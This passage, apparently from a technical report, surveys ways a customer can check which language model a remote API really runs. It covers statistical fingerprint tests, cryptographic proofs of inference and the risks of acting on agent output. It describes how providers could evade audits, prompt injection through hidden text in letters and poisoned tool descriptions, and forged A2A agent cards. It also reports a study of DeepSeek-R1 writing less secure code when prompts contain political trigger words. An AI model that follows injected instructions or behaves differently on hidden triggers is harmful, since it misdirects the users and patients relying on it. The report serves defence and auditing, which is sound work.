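A real tester doesn't know these percentages and has to estimate them from a sample, so the measured discrepancy will rarely be exactly zero, even for an honest endpoint. The permutation step shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. The tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the discrepancy. After repeating this hundreds of times, the tester counts how often the random groups differed at least as much as the real ones. If that happened less than 5% of the time, the tester rejects the idea that the two systems behave alike.

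If ten answers from each system split 7 to 3 and 5 to 5, about 65% of shuffles would produce a difference at least that large, so the clinic could not tell whether the systems differ. With 100 answers from each in the same proportions, fewer than 1% of shuffles would.

Exact matching works badly for long replies because a model seldom writes the same paragraph twice. Gao and colleagues instead counted the positions at which two replies had the same token or character. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, this test detected quantized models and models with a hidden watermark at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

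Most APIs return text rather than tokens, so a tester has to compare characters, which is harder. The test still detected every swap between different model families. It detected a swap between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in 75% of trials, but detected an 8-bit copy of the smaller model in only 7%.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Llama models. Each audit cost a dollar or less. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The outputs of Perplexity's version of one model differed from those of Meta's published weights as much as the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But Perplexity's replies were also less varied than the reference replies, which a different sampling setting could explain. Liang, one of the researchers,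 co-founded Together AI, and the researchers say they shared no results with any provider before publication. The survey describes the market at that time, and some of the endpoints no longer exist.

### Tests that need fewer requests

The rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues sends each prompt to the endpoint only once. The tester also runs the genuine model locally and generates 100 replies to the same prompt. The local model scores every reply, including the endpoint's, by how far down its list of likely next tokens each token appears. The tester then ranks the endpoint's reply among the 100 local ones, from least to most surprising. If the models are the same, these ranks should spread evenly over many prompts. If the endpoint's replies are consistently among the most surprising, its model differs from the genuine one.

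With 100 prompts, the test takes 100 API calls and 10,000 local replies. The researchers varied the share of requests that went to a substitute model from none to all, and scored the test by its average detection rate over that range. A perfect test would score close to 1, and a useless one about 0.05. The test scored 0.86 to 0.90 on models with hidden prompts that removed their safety limits. On copies quantized to 4 bits, it scored 0.39 to 0.64, better than Gao's test in each case. On 8-bit copies, both tests were close to useless, scoring between 0.04 and 0.16.

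The clinic could not use this test on a model whose weights the developer keeps secret. Bruckner's single-token fingerprints need only a trusted endpoint for comparison, such as the developer's own API. They work because language models are bad at choosing at random. When he asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 most often returned 47 and Llama 3.3 most often returned 53. His full set has ten such questions in four languages. For each question, the tester compares how often the endpoint being tested and the trusted one give each answer.

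With all 40 combinations, Bruckner could set the threshold to wrongly reject 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accept 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, both error rates were 10.6%. When most endpoints are honest, false alarms can outnumber correct detections at these error rates. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints served a substitute, a test with 7.3% errors would catch about 46 of them but also flag about 69 honest ones. A tester would need to follow up each alarm with a larger test.

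The method also excludes models that always reason before they answer, because it relies on the model's immediate answer. A reference from one company doesn't transfer perfectly to another company. Of 34 pairs of companies serving the same model, ten differed by more than some pairs of unrelated models do.

Ventor-QTest, which Wu and colleagues at Tencent published in August 2026, also relies on single tokens. It asks for a choice among a few digits, sometimes with stated odds. The reference has to report the probability of each token, so one request per prompt is enough there. The endpoint only has to return text. The tester sends it 12 prompts 50 times each and estimates the probabilities from the 600 replies, at a cost of about a third of a US cent. The test then measures the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

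D = Σ q × log(q ÷ p)

The sum is over the possible answers, where q is the endpoint's probability of giving an answer and p is the reference's. The clinic's toy endpoint would score 0.087. Wu and colleagues tested seven routes to a July 2026 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The official API, tested against itself, scored almost exactly zero. The six third-party routes scored between 0.12 and 0.57, and the test rejected all of them.

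Those six rejections don't give a detection rate, because the researchers didn't know what the six companies were running and didn't test known substitutes. The size of the gap was also a poor indicator of quality. Alibaba's route had the largest gap, 0.57, but completed 50.6% of a set of computer tasks, close to the official API's 53.9%. DigitalOcean's had a gap of only 0.13 but completed 37.1%, mostly because the agent ran out of time.

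A second part of Ventor-QTest looks for occasional large deviations that an average would hide. The endpoint writes 20 sequences of 500 tokens, and the reference calculates how surprising each token is. DigitalOcean had the most extreme sequences. The researchers suggest that rare deviations may do more damage in long tasks, where one bad step can spoil the result, but they can't confirm the link because they ran the two tests at different times.

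| Test | What the tester needs | Requests to the endpoint | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Replies from a trusted copy | 200 to 250 per test; ten tests for each verdict in the 2024 survey | Median detection of 77.4% for quantized and watermarked models |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The weights, run locally | 100 | Strong for hidden prompts, moderate for 4-bit copies, near chance for most 8-bit copies |
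| Single-token fingerprints | A trusted endpoint | About 120 to 600 | 10.6% to 7.3% errors of each kind |
| Ventor-QTest, first part | A trusted endpoint that reports token probabilities | 600 | Passed the official API and rejected six other routes; no trials with known substitutes |

### How a provider can escape detection

Small changes to a model are the hardest to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's replies from those of its 8-bit copies, and accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of classifier to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Ordinary benchmarks didn't help much either: a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.17% on a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit copy scored 77.84%. A substitute this similar may do little harm when sorting patient referrals, but a similar average score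 doesn't guarantee the same answers in rare and difficult cases.

A provider can also send most requests to the genuine model and the rest to the substitute. In the clinic's example, suppose the genuine model, which splits its answers 70/30, handles 80% of requests, and the substitute, which splits them 50/50, handles the other 20%. The endpoint then answers A 66% of the time overall. The discrepancy falls from 0.08 to 0.0032, a twenty-fifth of its previous size, and the clinic would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it. Cai and colleagues measured this effect with 8-bit copies of two large Llama models. When the copy answered 20% of requests, Gao's test rejected the endpoint about as often as it would reject an honest one.

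Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, report better results with questions about facts that a model has only partly learned. A model may repeatedly give the same wrong answer to an obscure question, while another model gives a different one. In simulations, their test detected 95% of cases in which a substitute answered only 15% of requests. It also detected all 155 full substitutions they tried, which were chosen because a provider could profit from them, and accepted all 16 controls with no substitution. It flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six real platforms. Once the reference answers have been collected, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

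*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, a test that uses only text to estimate the share of requests that go to a substitute model. It also tries to identify the substitute from a list of candidates, which the tester has to make sure includes the right model.

A provider that recognises an audit can defeat all of these methods. It can keep a list of published test questions, answer them with the genuine model and send everything else to the cheaper one. Repeating a prompt 50 times also looks unusual. To avoid detection, Zhu and colleagues send each prompt once and draw the prompts from real conversations, but they haven't tested whether a provider could still spot them. Bruckner proposes rewording his questions for each audit but also leaves testing this for later. Fang and colleagues generate new questions as old ones become known. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that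 a provider can train a substitute to imitate a model's fingerprint, and concede that no such test works against a provider that recognises it perfectly.

Every comparison also depends on a reference, and for a closed model the only one is an endpoint that the developer runs or authorises. A clinic can use that endpoint to check a reseller, but it has nothing independent to check the developer against. It can only compare the developer's current replies with earlier ones, which may reveal a change but not whether the first version was the advertised model. Many customers of shadow APIs use a reseller because the official API is closed to them, so they cannot easily check even the reseller.

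### Different behaviour, different model, deception

A failed test shows that an endpoint behaves differently from the reference on the prompts the tester used, but the cause may be trivial. When Zhu and colleagues ran Gao's test on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the test rejected the endpoint in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position and ruined the comparison. This would not have affected the clinic's booking software. With the space restored, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

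A tester can conclude that a different model is answering only with evidence for a particular alternative and reasons to rule out a hidden prompt, a changed setting or an error in the fingerprint. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from one model usually are to each other. This is strong evidence that the two models are related, but it doesn't show that Writer misled anyone, since companies can build products on open weights. Bruckner presents the result as a statistical finding and doesn't accuse Writer of fraud.

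Whether a provider deceived its customers depends on what it promised and what it knew, and the model's replies alone can't establish either. One of the six routes that Ventor-QTest rejected belongs to DeepInfra, which openly labels it as 8-bit, so its customers received what the label described. A reseller that charges the official price for GPT-5 and serves a small open model has broken its promise, but it may have bought access from another reseller and believed the label. Zhang and colleagues therefore call a mismatch between label and evidence a "deceptive model claim", and say that it doesn't establish the operator's intent. If an endpoint passed published tests but failed freshly written ones, that would be harder to explain as an accident, though an investigator would still want the routing rules, invoices and messages of the companies involved.

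The clinic can stop using an endpoint without proving any of this. It can invent referrals whose correct departments it knows, mix them into its normal traffic and compare the results with those from the developer's own API. This would catch a drop like the one on MedQA even when the fingerprint matched. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating light checks every day or every few thousand requests, because a reseller can change models at any time. They also advise keeping the raw replies so that someone can recheck them if a better test appears.

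## Proving that the advertised computation was run

Tests from outside fail if the provider recognises them. A proof of computation would instead give the clinic evidence that a particular model produced a particular reply from a particular letter.

The provider first has to fix which model it means. It publishes a commitment, usually a hash of the weights, which ties it to those weights. If it mixes in random data before hashing, nobody can use the hash to test guesses about the weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to prove as

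y = F(W, x, r)

where x is the request, y is the reply, W is the committed weights and r is the random seed for picking tokens. F is the procedure for running the model. The provider must not choose the seed, or it could try many and keep the reply it likes best. Methods for checking the claim differ mainly in what the checker has to hold and whom the checker has to trust.

### Checking with a copy of the weights

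Someone who has the weights can run the model again, but rounding differences can change a token, so comparing the two texts is unreliable. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead compares numbers from inside the model. As the provider's model answers, software packs the largest values from its final layer into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, storing all the values for those tokens would take 262 kilobytes. The checker runs the request and the finished reply through its own copy of the model and compares the results with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. This is much faster than generating the reply, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. In tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms.

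*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) instead removes most of the randomness by having the provider and the checker use the same seed. The checker's copy of the model should then pick the same token at nearly every step, while a different model will disagree more often. Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that *DiFR* separated 4-bit copies from the genuine model with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can simulate a GPU's rounding exactly. The method is intended for inspectors under international agreements, who would re-run a facility's work on their own machines.

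If the clinic used an open model, it could hire an auditor with suitable hardware to run such checks on a sample of its letters. It could not do this with a closed model because, as Song points out, these methods require the weights, the full readable context and the seed. The context includes any hidden instructions and reasoning.

### Trusting a chip or an auditor

With hardware attestation, the customer can check which weights were used without having a copy of them. If the attested code loads only weights with a particular hash, a valid report ties the reply to those weights. A well-configured server loses only a few per cent of its speed, but the customer still has to trust the chip maker and whoever guards the building. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) also object in *IMMACULATE* that the method limits providers to particular NVIDIA processors, although Google has since introduced a version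 of its own chip that supports confidential computing.

In *IMMACULATE*, an auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's. The provider commits to its model in advance and, as it answers, to the scores the model gives the candidate tokens at each step. After the auditor receives the reply, the provider must prove how far those scores were from the scores of an ideal, full-precision run of the committed model. The ideal run has to use the same tokens as the real one, because otherwise a tiny rounding difference early on could make the two texts diverge. The distances are small and stable if they come only from ordinary rounding, larger if the provider substituted another model, and more spread out if it used lower precision.

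The auditor needs few requests compared with the provider's total traffic. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and a proof exposes a cheated reply only 1% of the time. Each audited request then has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider. For a 95% chance overall, the auditor needs

N = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − 0.001) ≈ 3,000

requests. A large service answers billions a day, so the cost of 3,000 proofs is negligible, and the prototype slowed the server by only about 1%. The method assumes that the auditor is honest, that the provider can't recognise the auditor's requests, and that a dishonest provider cheats on at least a tenth of them. It gives the clinic evidence about the provider's general conduct. The reply about Mrs Halvorsen could still be one that nobody audited.

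### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the proof would show that weights matching the published commitment turned this letter into this reply. The clinic could check it without an auditor and without learning any of the weights.

In outline, the provider writes every intermediate number of the computation into a table. For a 4,096-token exchange with a 32-billion-parameter model, Solberg's table has more than 100 billion entries. The entries must satisfy rules, such as one being the product of two others. The provider encodes the table as polynomials and commits to them. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so even one wrong entry produces a polynomial that differs from the correct one almost everywhere. The checker tests random points, which *Sable*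 draws from about 2^124 possibilities, so a cheating provider would almost certainly be caught. The software derives these points from a hash of what the provider has already committed to, which avoids a live exchange with every checker. In a zero-knowledge version, the provider also adds random numbers to mask the values it has to reveal.

These proofs work with whole numbers, but models normally run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding depends on the machine, so the provider must serve a whole-number version of its model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original, and picked the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. Proving a 4,096-token exchange took 92.5 seconds on one GPU, about 50 times as long as running the model, and cost 6.4 cents. The proof is 135 megabytes,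 and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

*Sable* does not yet hide anything. After about 19,000 of its proofs, someone could reconstruct the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg uses for comparison, hides the weights. It handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. By default, a proof covers only one token, the most likely one to follow a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

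Methods with weaker guarantees can be faster. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes a protocol based on secure multi-party computation, in which several machines compute jointly on data that none of them sees in full. For one pass through a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the protocol was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method in the paper's comparison.

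### Committing once and checking random pieces

FlashProve-Next, which Song, an independent researcher, published in November 2026, is a separate project from Anthropic's. It lets the provider keep its ordinary floating-point software and proves only a random sample of the work. For the clinic it would run as follows:

1. The provider publishes an identifier that commits it to the weights, the number formats, any hidden instructions and the rule for picking tokens.
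2. The clinic sends its letter with a fresh random number, so the provider can't reuse an old reply and its proof.
3. The model answers while software records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation, such as a matrix multiplication.
4. The provider commits to this recording. A hash of the commitment, the request and the reply determines which blocks to check.
5. For each selected block, the provider proves that the recorded output follows from the recorded inputs and the committed weights, within a margin for rounding.
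6. The clinic checks the proof on an ordinary processor.

The provider can't find out in advance which blocks will be checked and compute only those honestly, because the selection depends on a recording it has already committed to. Each check covers one short step, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer. The clinic would also notice if a router had changed the letter or the reply, since the proof covers both.

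The rounding margin has to be wide enough that honest providers pass the check. In tests on five models, none of 1.85 million honestly run blocks of matrix computation fell outside it. But a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, caused errors of up to 39 times the margin in honestly run computations on two small models. Song therefore requires more precise arithmetic, which slowed a test server by 1.2 to 2.7%.

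### How many checks are enough

Suppose a share s of the work is bad, measured by its computing cost. A random check lands on good work with probability 1 − s. If the provider has to pass k independent checks, all of them land on good work with probability (1 − s)^k. The chance of detection is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s)^k

With s = 0.5 and k = 105, the chance of escape is 0.5^105 = 2^-105, or about 2.5 × 10^-32. With s = 0.1 and k = 691, it is 0.9^691, which is also about 2^-105, since the base-2 logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.152 and 691 × −0.152 ≈ −105.

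Ten checks would catch a computation with half its blocks wrong 99.9% of the time. The design uses 105 because the provider can retry in private. If it changes a random value in its commitment, the hash changes and selects different blocks. It could repeat this until every selected block is correct, then send only that proof. Song allows for 2^64 attempts over the life of the service. The chance that any of them passes all 105 checks is at most 2^64 × 2^-105 = 2^-41, half of the 2^-40 that the design permits for all errors together. In another version, someone outside the provider supplies a random seed after the provider has committed. That version allows for 2^30 attempts and aims for an overall error of 2^-20, so it needs only 51 checks.

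A small amount of bad work is harder to hit, so catching it takes more checks. To keep the chance of escape at 2^-105, the provider needs

k = 72.8 ÷ −ln(1 − s)

checks, rounded up. For small s, −ln(1 − s) is close to s, so halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of checks.

FlashProve-Next draws this many samples from each of three pools, which cover processing the input, generating the reply and choosing its tokens. With a single pool, a provider could hide cheating when the prompt is long. If the prompt has 10,000 tokens and the reply has 500, generating the reply takes only about 5% of the computation, so the provider could use a smaller model for the whole reply and only about 5% of the pool would be wrong.

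| Smallest bad share the guarantee covers | Checks per pool | Checks in total | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

### What the default setting lets through

By default, the guarantee does not cover a provider that skips just under half of the work in a pool or replaces just under half of the tokens. Song chose this threshold because the usual ways to save money affect more than half. If the provider substitutes a different model, every block is bad. If it quantizes every matrix multiplication, at least 68% of the work, measured by computation, is bad.

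The clinic also has to worry about changes that save the provider no money. Suppose the provider runs the right model but replaces "urgent" with "routine" in a 200-token reply. If the word is one token, it makes up 0.5% of the reply, and 105 checks would catch it with probability 1 − 0.995^105, or 41%. The provider could retry until the checks missed it. Song declares such small changes out of scope. A proof that covers every token, as *Sable*'s does, would expose the change.

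Song also excludes some cheats that do save money. With long inputs, a provider can skip earlier tokens that receive little attention, because this changes the output less than ordinary rounding does. An idealised version of this cheat saved 34 to 55% of the computation on inputs of about 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more value per step cut the saving to 19 to 37%. A more elaborate cheat blanks out most of the model's work on the prompt and adjusts later steps to match. Song estimates that it could save about 70% of the cost of processing the prompt, but nobody has measured its effect on the quality of the answers.

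A provider could also skip layers, record zeros and pass the checks on them, because any matrix multiplied by zeros gives zeros. In a test, this saved 38% of the computation while only 0.011% of the work counted as bad. To fix this, FlashProve-Next now also counts work as bad if it depends on a nearby step that failed. The paper gives two figures for the share of bad work under the new rule, 98.7% in a table and 38% in the text. If the lower figure is right, the share is below the default threshold.

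### How far the proofs are from the largest models

Solberg and Song report the following times. The systems ran on different hardware and proved different things, so the times can't be used to rank them. zkLLM is an earlier zero-knowledge system.

| System | Parameters | What the run covered | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| Sable | 32.5 billion | 4,096 tokens, weights not hidden | 92.5 seconds |
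| Anthropic's FlashProve | 400.7 billion, about 16 billion used per token | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens, one token checked for each | 223 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | One reply, 153 checks | 570 seconds |
| FlashProve-Next | 4 billion | One reply, 6 checks | 273 seconds |

An earlier version of FlashProve-Next ran all 315 checks on the 0.6-billion-parameter model. This took 3,878 seconds on a gaming GPU, about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply. The newer version is faster and produces smaller proofs, at 8 megabytes, but Song has not finished the mathematical argument that these proofs hide everything they should.

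No run of FlashProve-Next has yet produced a complete proof for a model with more than 4 billion parameters, and the 4-billion run used far too few checks to give the stated guarantee. On a 30-billion-parameter model, Song tested only one component, which revealed the weights it used and did not tie the computation to the reply the customer received. The clinic's provider probably runs a much larger model.

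Even for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, proving a reply took about 103 times as long as generating it, so a provider that proved one reply in a hundred would roughly double its computing bill. Song suggests proving at most 1% of replies, chosen at random, for now. The provider would still have to commit to every reply, but the clinic would receive proofs for only a few of its letters, and on these figures each proof would arrive nearly ten minutes after the answer.

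### Paying for hidden reasoning

Many models reason at length before they answer, and some providers hide this reasoning but bill for it as output. In one of Song's tests, the model wrote 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token answer, so a customer would pay for 126 tokens but see only the answer.

The provider could report tokens that the model never generated. Guo and colleagues point out that a false count does not show in the answer. Therefore, no test of the answers can detect it. A customer can compare a router's counts with those of the official API, but has nothing to check the official counts against.

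*IMMACULATE* treats each invented token as an extra step that the committed model did not take. An audit can show whether the reported token count matches the computation for the requests it samples. With enough requests, it can show that a provider is unlikely to be inflating a tenth or more of its bills. It can't confirm the count for a request it didn't sample, so the clinic couldn't use it to dispute a particular charge.

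In FlashProve-Next, the proof covers the reported token count, and the provider's commitment includes the hidden reasoning. For any reply that came with a proof, the clinic could check the count without reading the reasoning. The random checks on token choice also apply to hidden tokens, so they could expose filler the provider inserted. But with the default threshold, the guarantee covers filler only if the filler makes up at least half of the generated tokens.

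Both methods need the provider's cooperation, and neither can show that the reasoning was necessary. If the committed model generates 5,000 tokens of needless reasoning before choosing a department, the token count is still correct and the clinic pays for all of them.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that the committed weights produced a reply, but the clinic also needs to know that those weights belong to the advertised model. If *Sable* is an open model, anyone can check this by computing the commitment from the published file and comparing it with the developer's. For a closed model, the clinic has to trust the developer, who could commit to a weaker model from the start and still produce valid proofs. Song also cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a model has a large published design but many of its weights do almost nothing, so running it takes far less compute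 than its size suggests. The commitment does stop the developer from switching models later under the same identifier.

FlashProve-Next shows that the provider holds a consistent record of the computation, but not which machine did the work. The clinic therefore can't use it to confirm that the computation ran in a particular country. The provider can still read and store the letter.

A proof also doesn't show that the model is accurate, built in good faith or safe. If the committed model tends to treat fainting as routine and therefore gives Mrs Halvorsen a late appointment, the proof will still be valid. The same is true if someone has trained the model to favour one hospital, or to behave well except when a certain phrase appears. Song excludes such hidden triggers from the design's guarantees and cites research in which the trigger was a harmless-looking rounding difference between machines.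 FlashProve-Next has to tolerate such differences, or it would reject honest providers.

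## Acting on what a remote model or agent sends back

A reply may be unsafe to act on even if it is signed and the clinic has a valid proof that the advertised model produced it. The model may have made a mistake, or followed an instruction that someone hid in the material it read (prompt injection). Its developer may also have trained it, deliberately or not, to behave differently in certain circumstances. Checks on the route and the model's identity do not detect these problems, because the clinic receives exactly what the model produced.

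### Ordinary mistakes

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, measured how often agents fail at office work when nobody is attacking them. Rai built a simulated company with 42 tools for jobs such as billing, calendars and customer records, and gave three open models tasks there. Rai scored each task with a program that checked the company's records rather than relying on the model's own account. With ordinary tool calls, Qwen3.8-27B completed 85.7% of the tasks and Nemotron-3-Nano 36.1%. These are small models running with their reasoning switched off, so a stronger remote model would probably fail less often.

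Success also depended on how well Rai described the tools. When the models wrote short programs to call them, removing the description of what each tool returns lowered the success rate of Google's Gemma model from 89.1% to 66.4%. A clinic that sends a vague definition of `book_appointment` may therefore cause some of the errors it blames on the provider. It can also copy Rai's method of checking by reading each appointment back from the calendar instead of relying on the model's confirmation.

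### Instructions hidden in the material

A language model receives the clinic's instructions and the referral letter as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably stops it from treating a sentence in the letter as an instruction. A patient who wanted to jump the queue could add a line in white text asking for the first urgent slot, and the receptionist would not see it.

The clinic can inspect the letter, but it often can't inspect the other material that the remote side reads. If the provider's servers search the web while answering, the model may read a hostile page that never passes through the clinic's software. A remote agent also has its own documents, tools and helpers.

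Prompt injection redirected agents in 42.6% of tasks in Luo and colleagues' benchmark, but the rate depends heavily on the model. VentureBeat reports that NIST, the US standards institute, found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking.

Rai tested an attack that works even earlier, when an agent chooses its tools. An agent connected to hundreds of tools may rely on a second model to pick the few it needs, based on descriptions written by the tools' owners. Rai found that a poisoned description could fully steer a general-purpose language model prompted to do the picking, so a remote tool can influence an agent before the agent calls it. A specialised model that scores each tool behaved differently.

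### DeepSeek and the trigger words

In November 2025 the US security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open model, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*). The researchers said they ran the published weights directly, so a filter on DeepSeek's own service could not explain the result.

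The team paired each of 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt. In one version, for example, the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The team sent each combination five times, which gave 30,250 requests per model, and a second language model rated the security of the code on a five-point scale.

When the prompt contained no trigger words, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare reports a rate of 16% for a Western open model in the same test. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline rate.

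The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning. In a follow-up test, the team asked several times for a website for a Uyghur community, and every version had severe flaws, while websites for a football fan club had milder ones. One of the Uyghur community websites had a working sign-up form and an administrator's page that anyone could open without logging in.

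The headline figure makes the evidence for the size of the effect look stronger than it is. CrowdStrike collected 250 answers for each system prompt, so the Tibet result is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. The baseline probably also comes from 250 answers. If so, chance alone would produce a gap that large for about one prompt in 100, and CrowdStrike tested 120 alternative prompts, so one such result would not be surprising. CrowdStrike reports that several triggers had statistically significant effects but does not publish the calculations. The model that rated the code agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Its error rate is about as large as the Tibet effect, although errors could create the effect only if they were more common for prompts with trigger words.

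CrowdStrike had described similar results to the press two months earlier. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) collects those reports and treats the intent as speculative. An independent study, *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), found that DeepSeek-R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics differed from those of a group of mostly Western models. The copy on Amazon's cloud showed no such difference. Because the study did not test code, it supports the idea that the model's behaviour is politically sensitive but does not replicate the security result. CrowdStrike's article includes no response from DeepSeek.

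CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training for political conformity gave the model negative associations with certain names, and that these associations affected unrelated work. CrowdStrike has no direct evidence for this explanation.

A clinic can look for such behaviour without knowing the cause. It can send the same invented referral several times, changing only details that should not matter, such as the patient's town or employer, and compare the departments and urgency levels that come back. Redaction also helps, because a name can't trigger the behaviour if the model never receives it.

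### A program that serves two masters

The damage from a bad reply depends on what the clinic's software is allowed to do with it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, and choose a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. One customer chose the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

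The compiler had permission to access the billing file, although the customer did not. It had one authority from the customer and another from the company, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy considered having it check for the billing file's name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to keep a list of them and update it whenever a new one appeared.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler uses it to write the output. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for it to give the compiler.

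The clinic's booking software is in the same position as the compiler. It has permission to book for any patient, but a person who writes a letter has no such permission. Because the `book_appointment` tool takes a patient reference, an instruction hidden in the letter could make the model request a booking for a different patient. The software would receive a well-formed request for a real patient and carry it out with the clinic's authority.

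To apply Hardy's solution, the clinic would remove the patient reference from the tool's inputs. Before sending Mrs Halvorsen's letter, the software would create a permission to make one booking for her only, and keep it on the clinic's machine. When the model chose a department and date, the software would attach the permission to them. A hostile letter could still get her a bad appointment, but it could not affect any other patient.

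### Meeting a remote agent

The clinic might delegate the whole job to a scheduling agent run by the hospital. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises such exchanges between agents that don't reveal their internal workings to each other. Google published it in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts it, counts more than 150 supporting organisations. Version 1.0 came out in March 2026. An exchange runs roughly as follows:

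1. The clinic's software downloads the hospital's agent card from a fixed path on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, its network addresses and how to log in.
2. The software checks the card's digital signature, if there is one.
3. It sends a message, and the hospital's agent opens a task with an identifier and a status.
4. The software follows the status until the task is complete, fails or needs permission for something.

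The card determines where the clinic sends its letters, so a forged one is dangerous. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In one, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. In the other, the attacker puts hostile instructions in the card's descriptions, which the clinic's own model may read when it chooses an agent.

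A signature makes it possible to detect changes to a genuine card. However, *Card Signing*, from the AG2 toolkit's documentation, describes signing and checking as separate options, so a hospital can sign its card without the clinic checking the signature. Even if the signature is valid, the clinic still has to decide whether the key belongs to an organisation it wants to deal with.

A2A requires the remote agent to check that a caller may see or change a task, but lets each operator set its own rules. The protocol also has no field for the action a caller wants. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the remote agent infers the action from free text. A filter between the clinic and the hospital therefore can't simply allow "book" and block "cancel". AGNTCY, an open project on agent identity, suggests an extension in which the caller declares the action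 in advance. The declaration could only narrow the caller's permissions, because otherwise a caller could gain permissions by declaring them.

An agent can pause a task when it needs permission, for example to move another patient to make room. If several agents are involved, the request passes up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. A2A does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, but it forbids agents from assuming that one approval covers later messages in the same task. Ghumare advises sending any credentials outside the chain, because every agent in the chain can read what passes through it.

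### Remote tool servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect agents to tools, including tools on other organisations' servers. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July 2026 revision of the protocol's rules, makes access control optional. A server that follows these rules refuses any request without an access token and indicates where to get one. The user approves the connection, and an authorisation server issues a token with certain permissions, called scopes. The client must name the tool server it wants the token for, and the tool server must reject tokens issued for any other server.

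If a later request needs more scopes, the server rejects it and lists the missing ones. The client then asks for a new token with both its old scopes and the new ones, so that it keeps its existing access. An agent's permissions can therefore grow over a long job without anyone deciding that it needs all of them at once.

| Mechanism | What it establishes | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
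| Signed A2A agent card | The holder of a key published this card and nobody has changed it | Who holds the key, and whether the agent does what the card describes |
| A2A task checks | The operator's rules let this caller see or change the task | The rules themselves, and what the agent does while working |
| A2A pause for permission | The agent has asked before going further | What the permission covers and when it ends |
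| MCP access token | An authorisation server gave this client certain scopes at this server | The tools' descriptions, their results and the server's own suppliers |

### Handing authority down a chain

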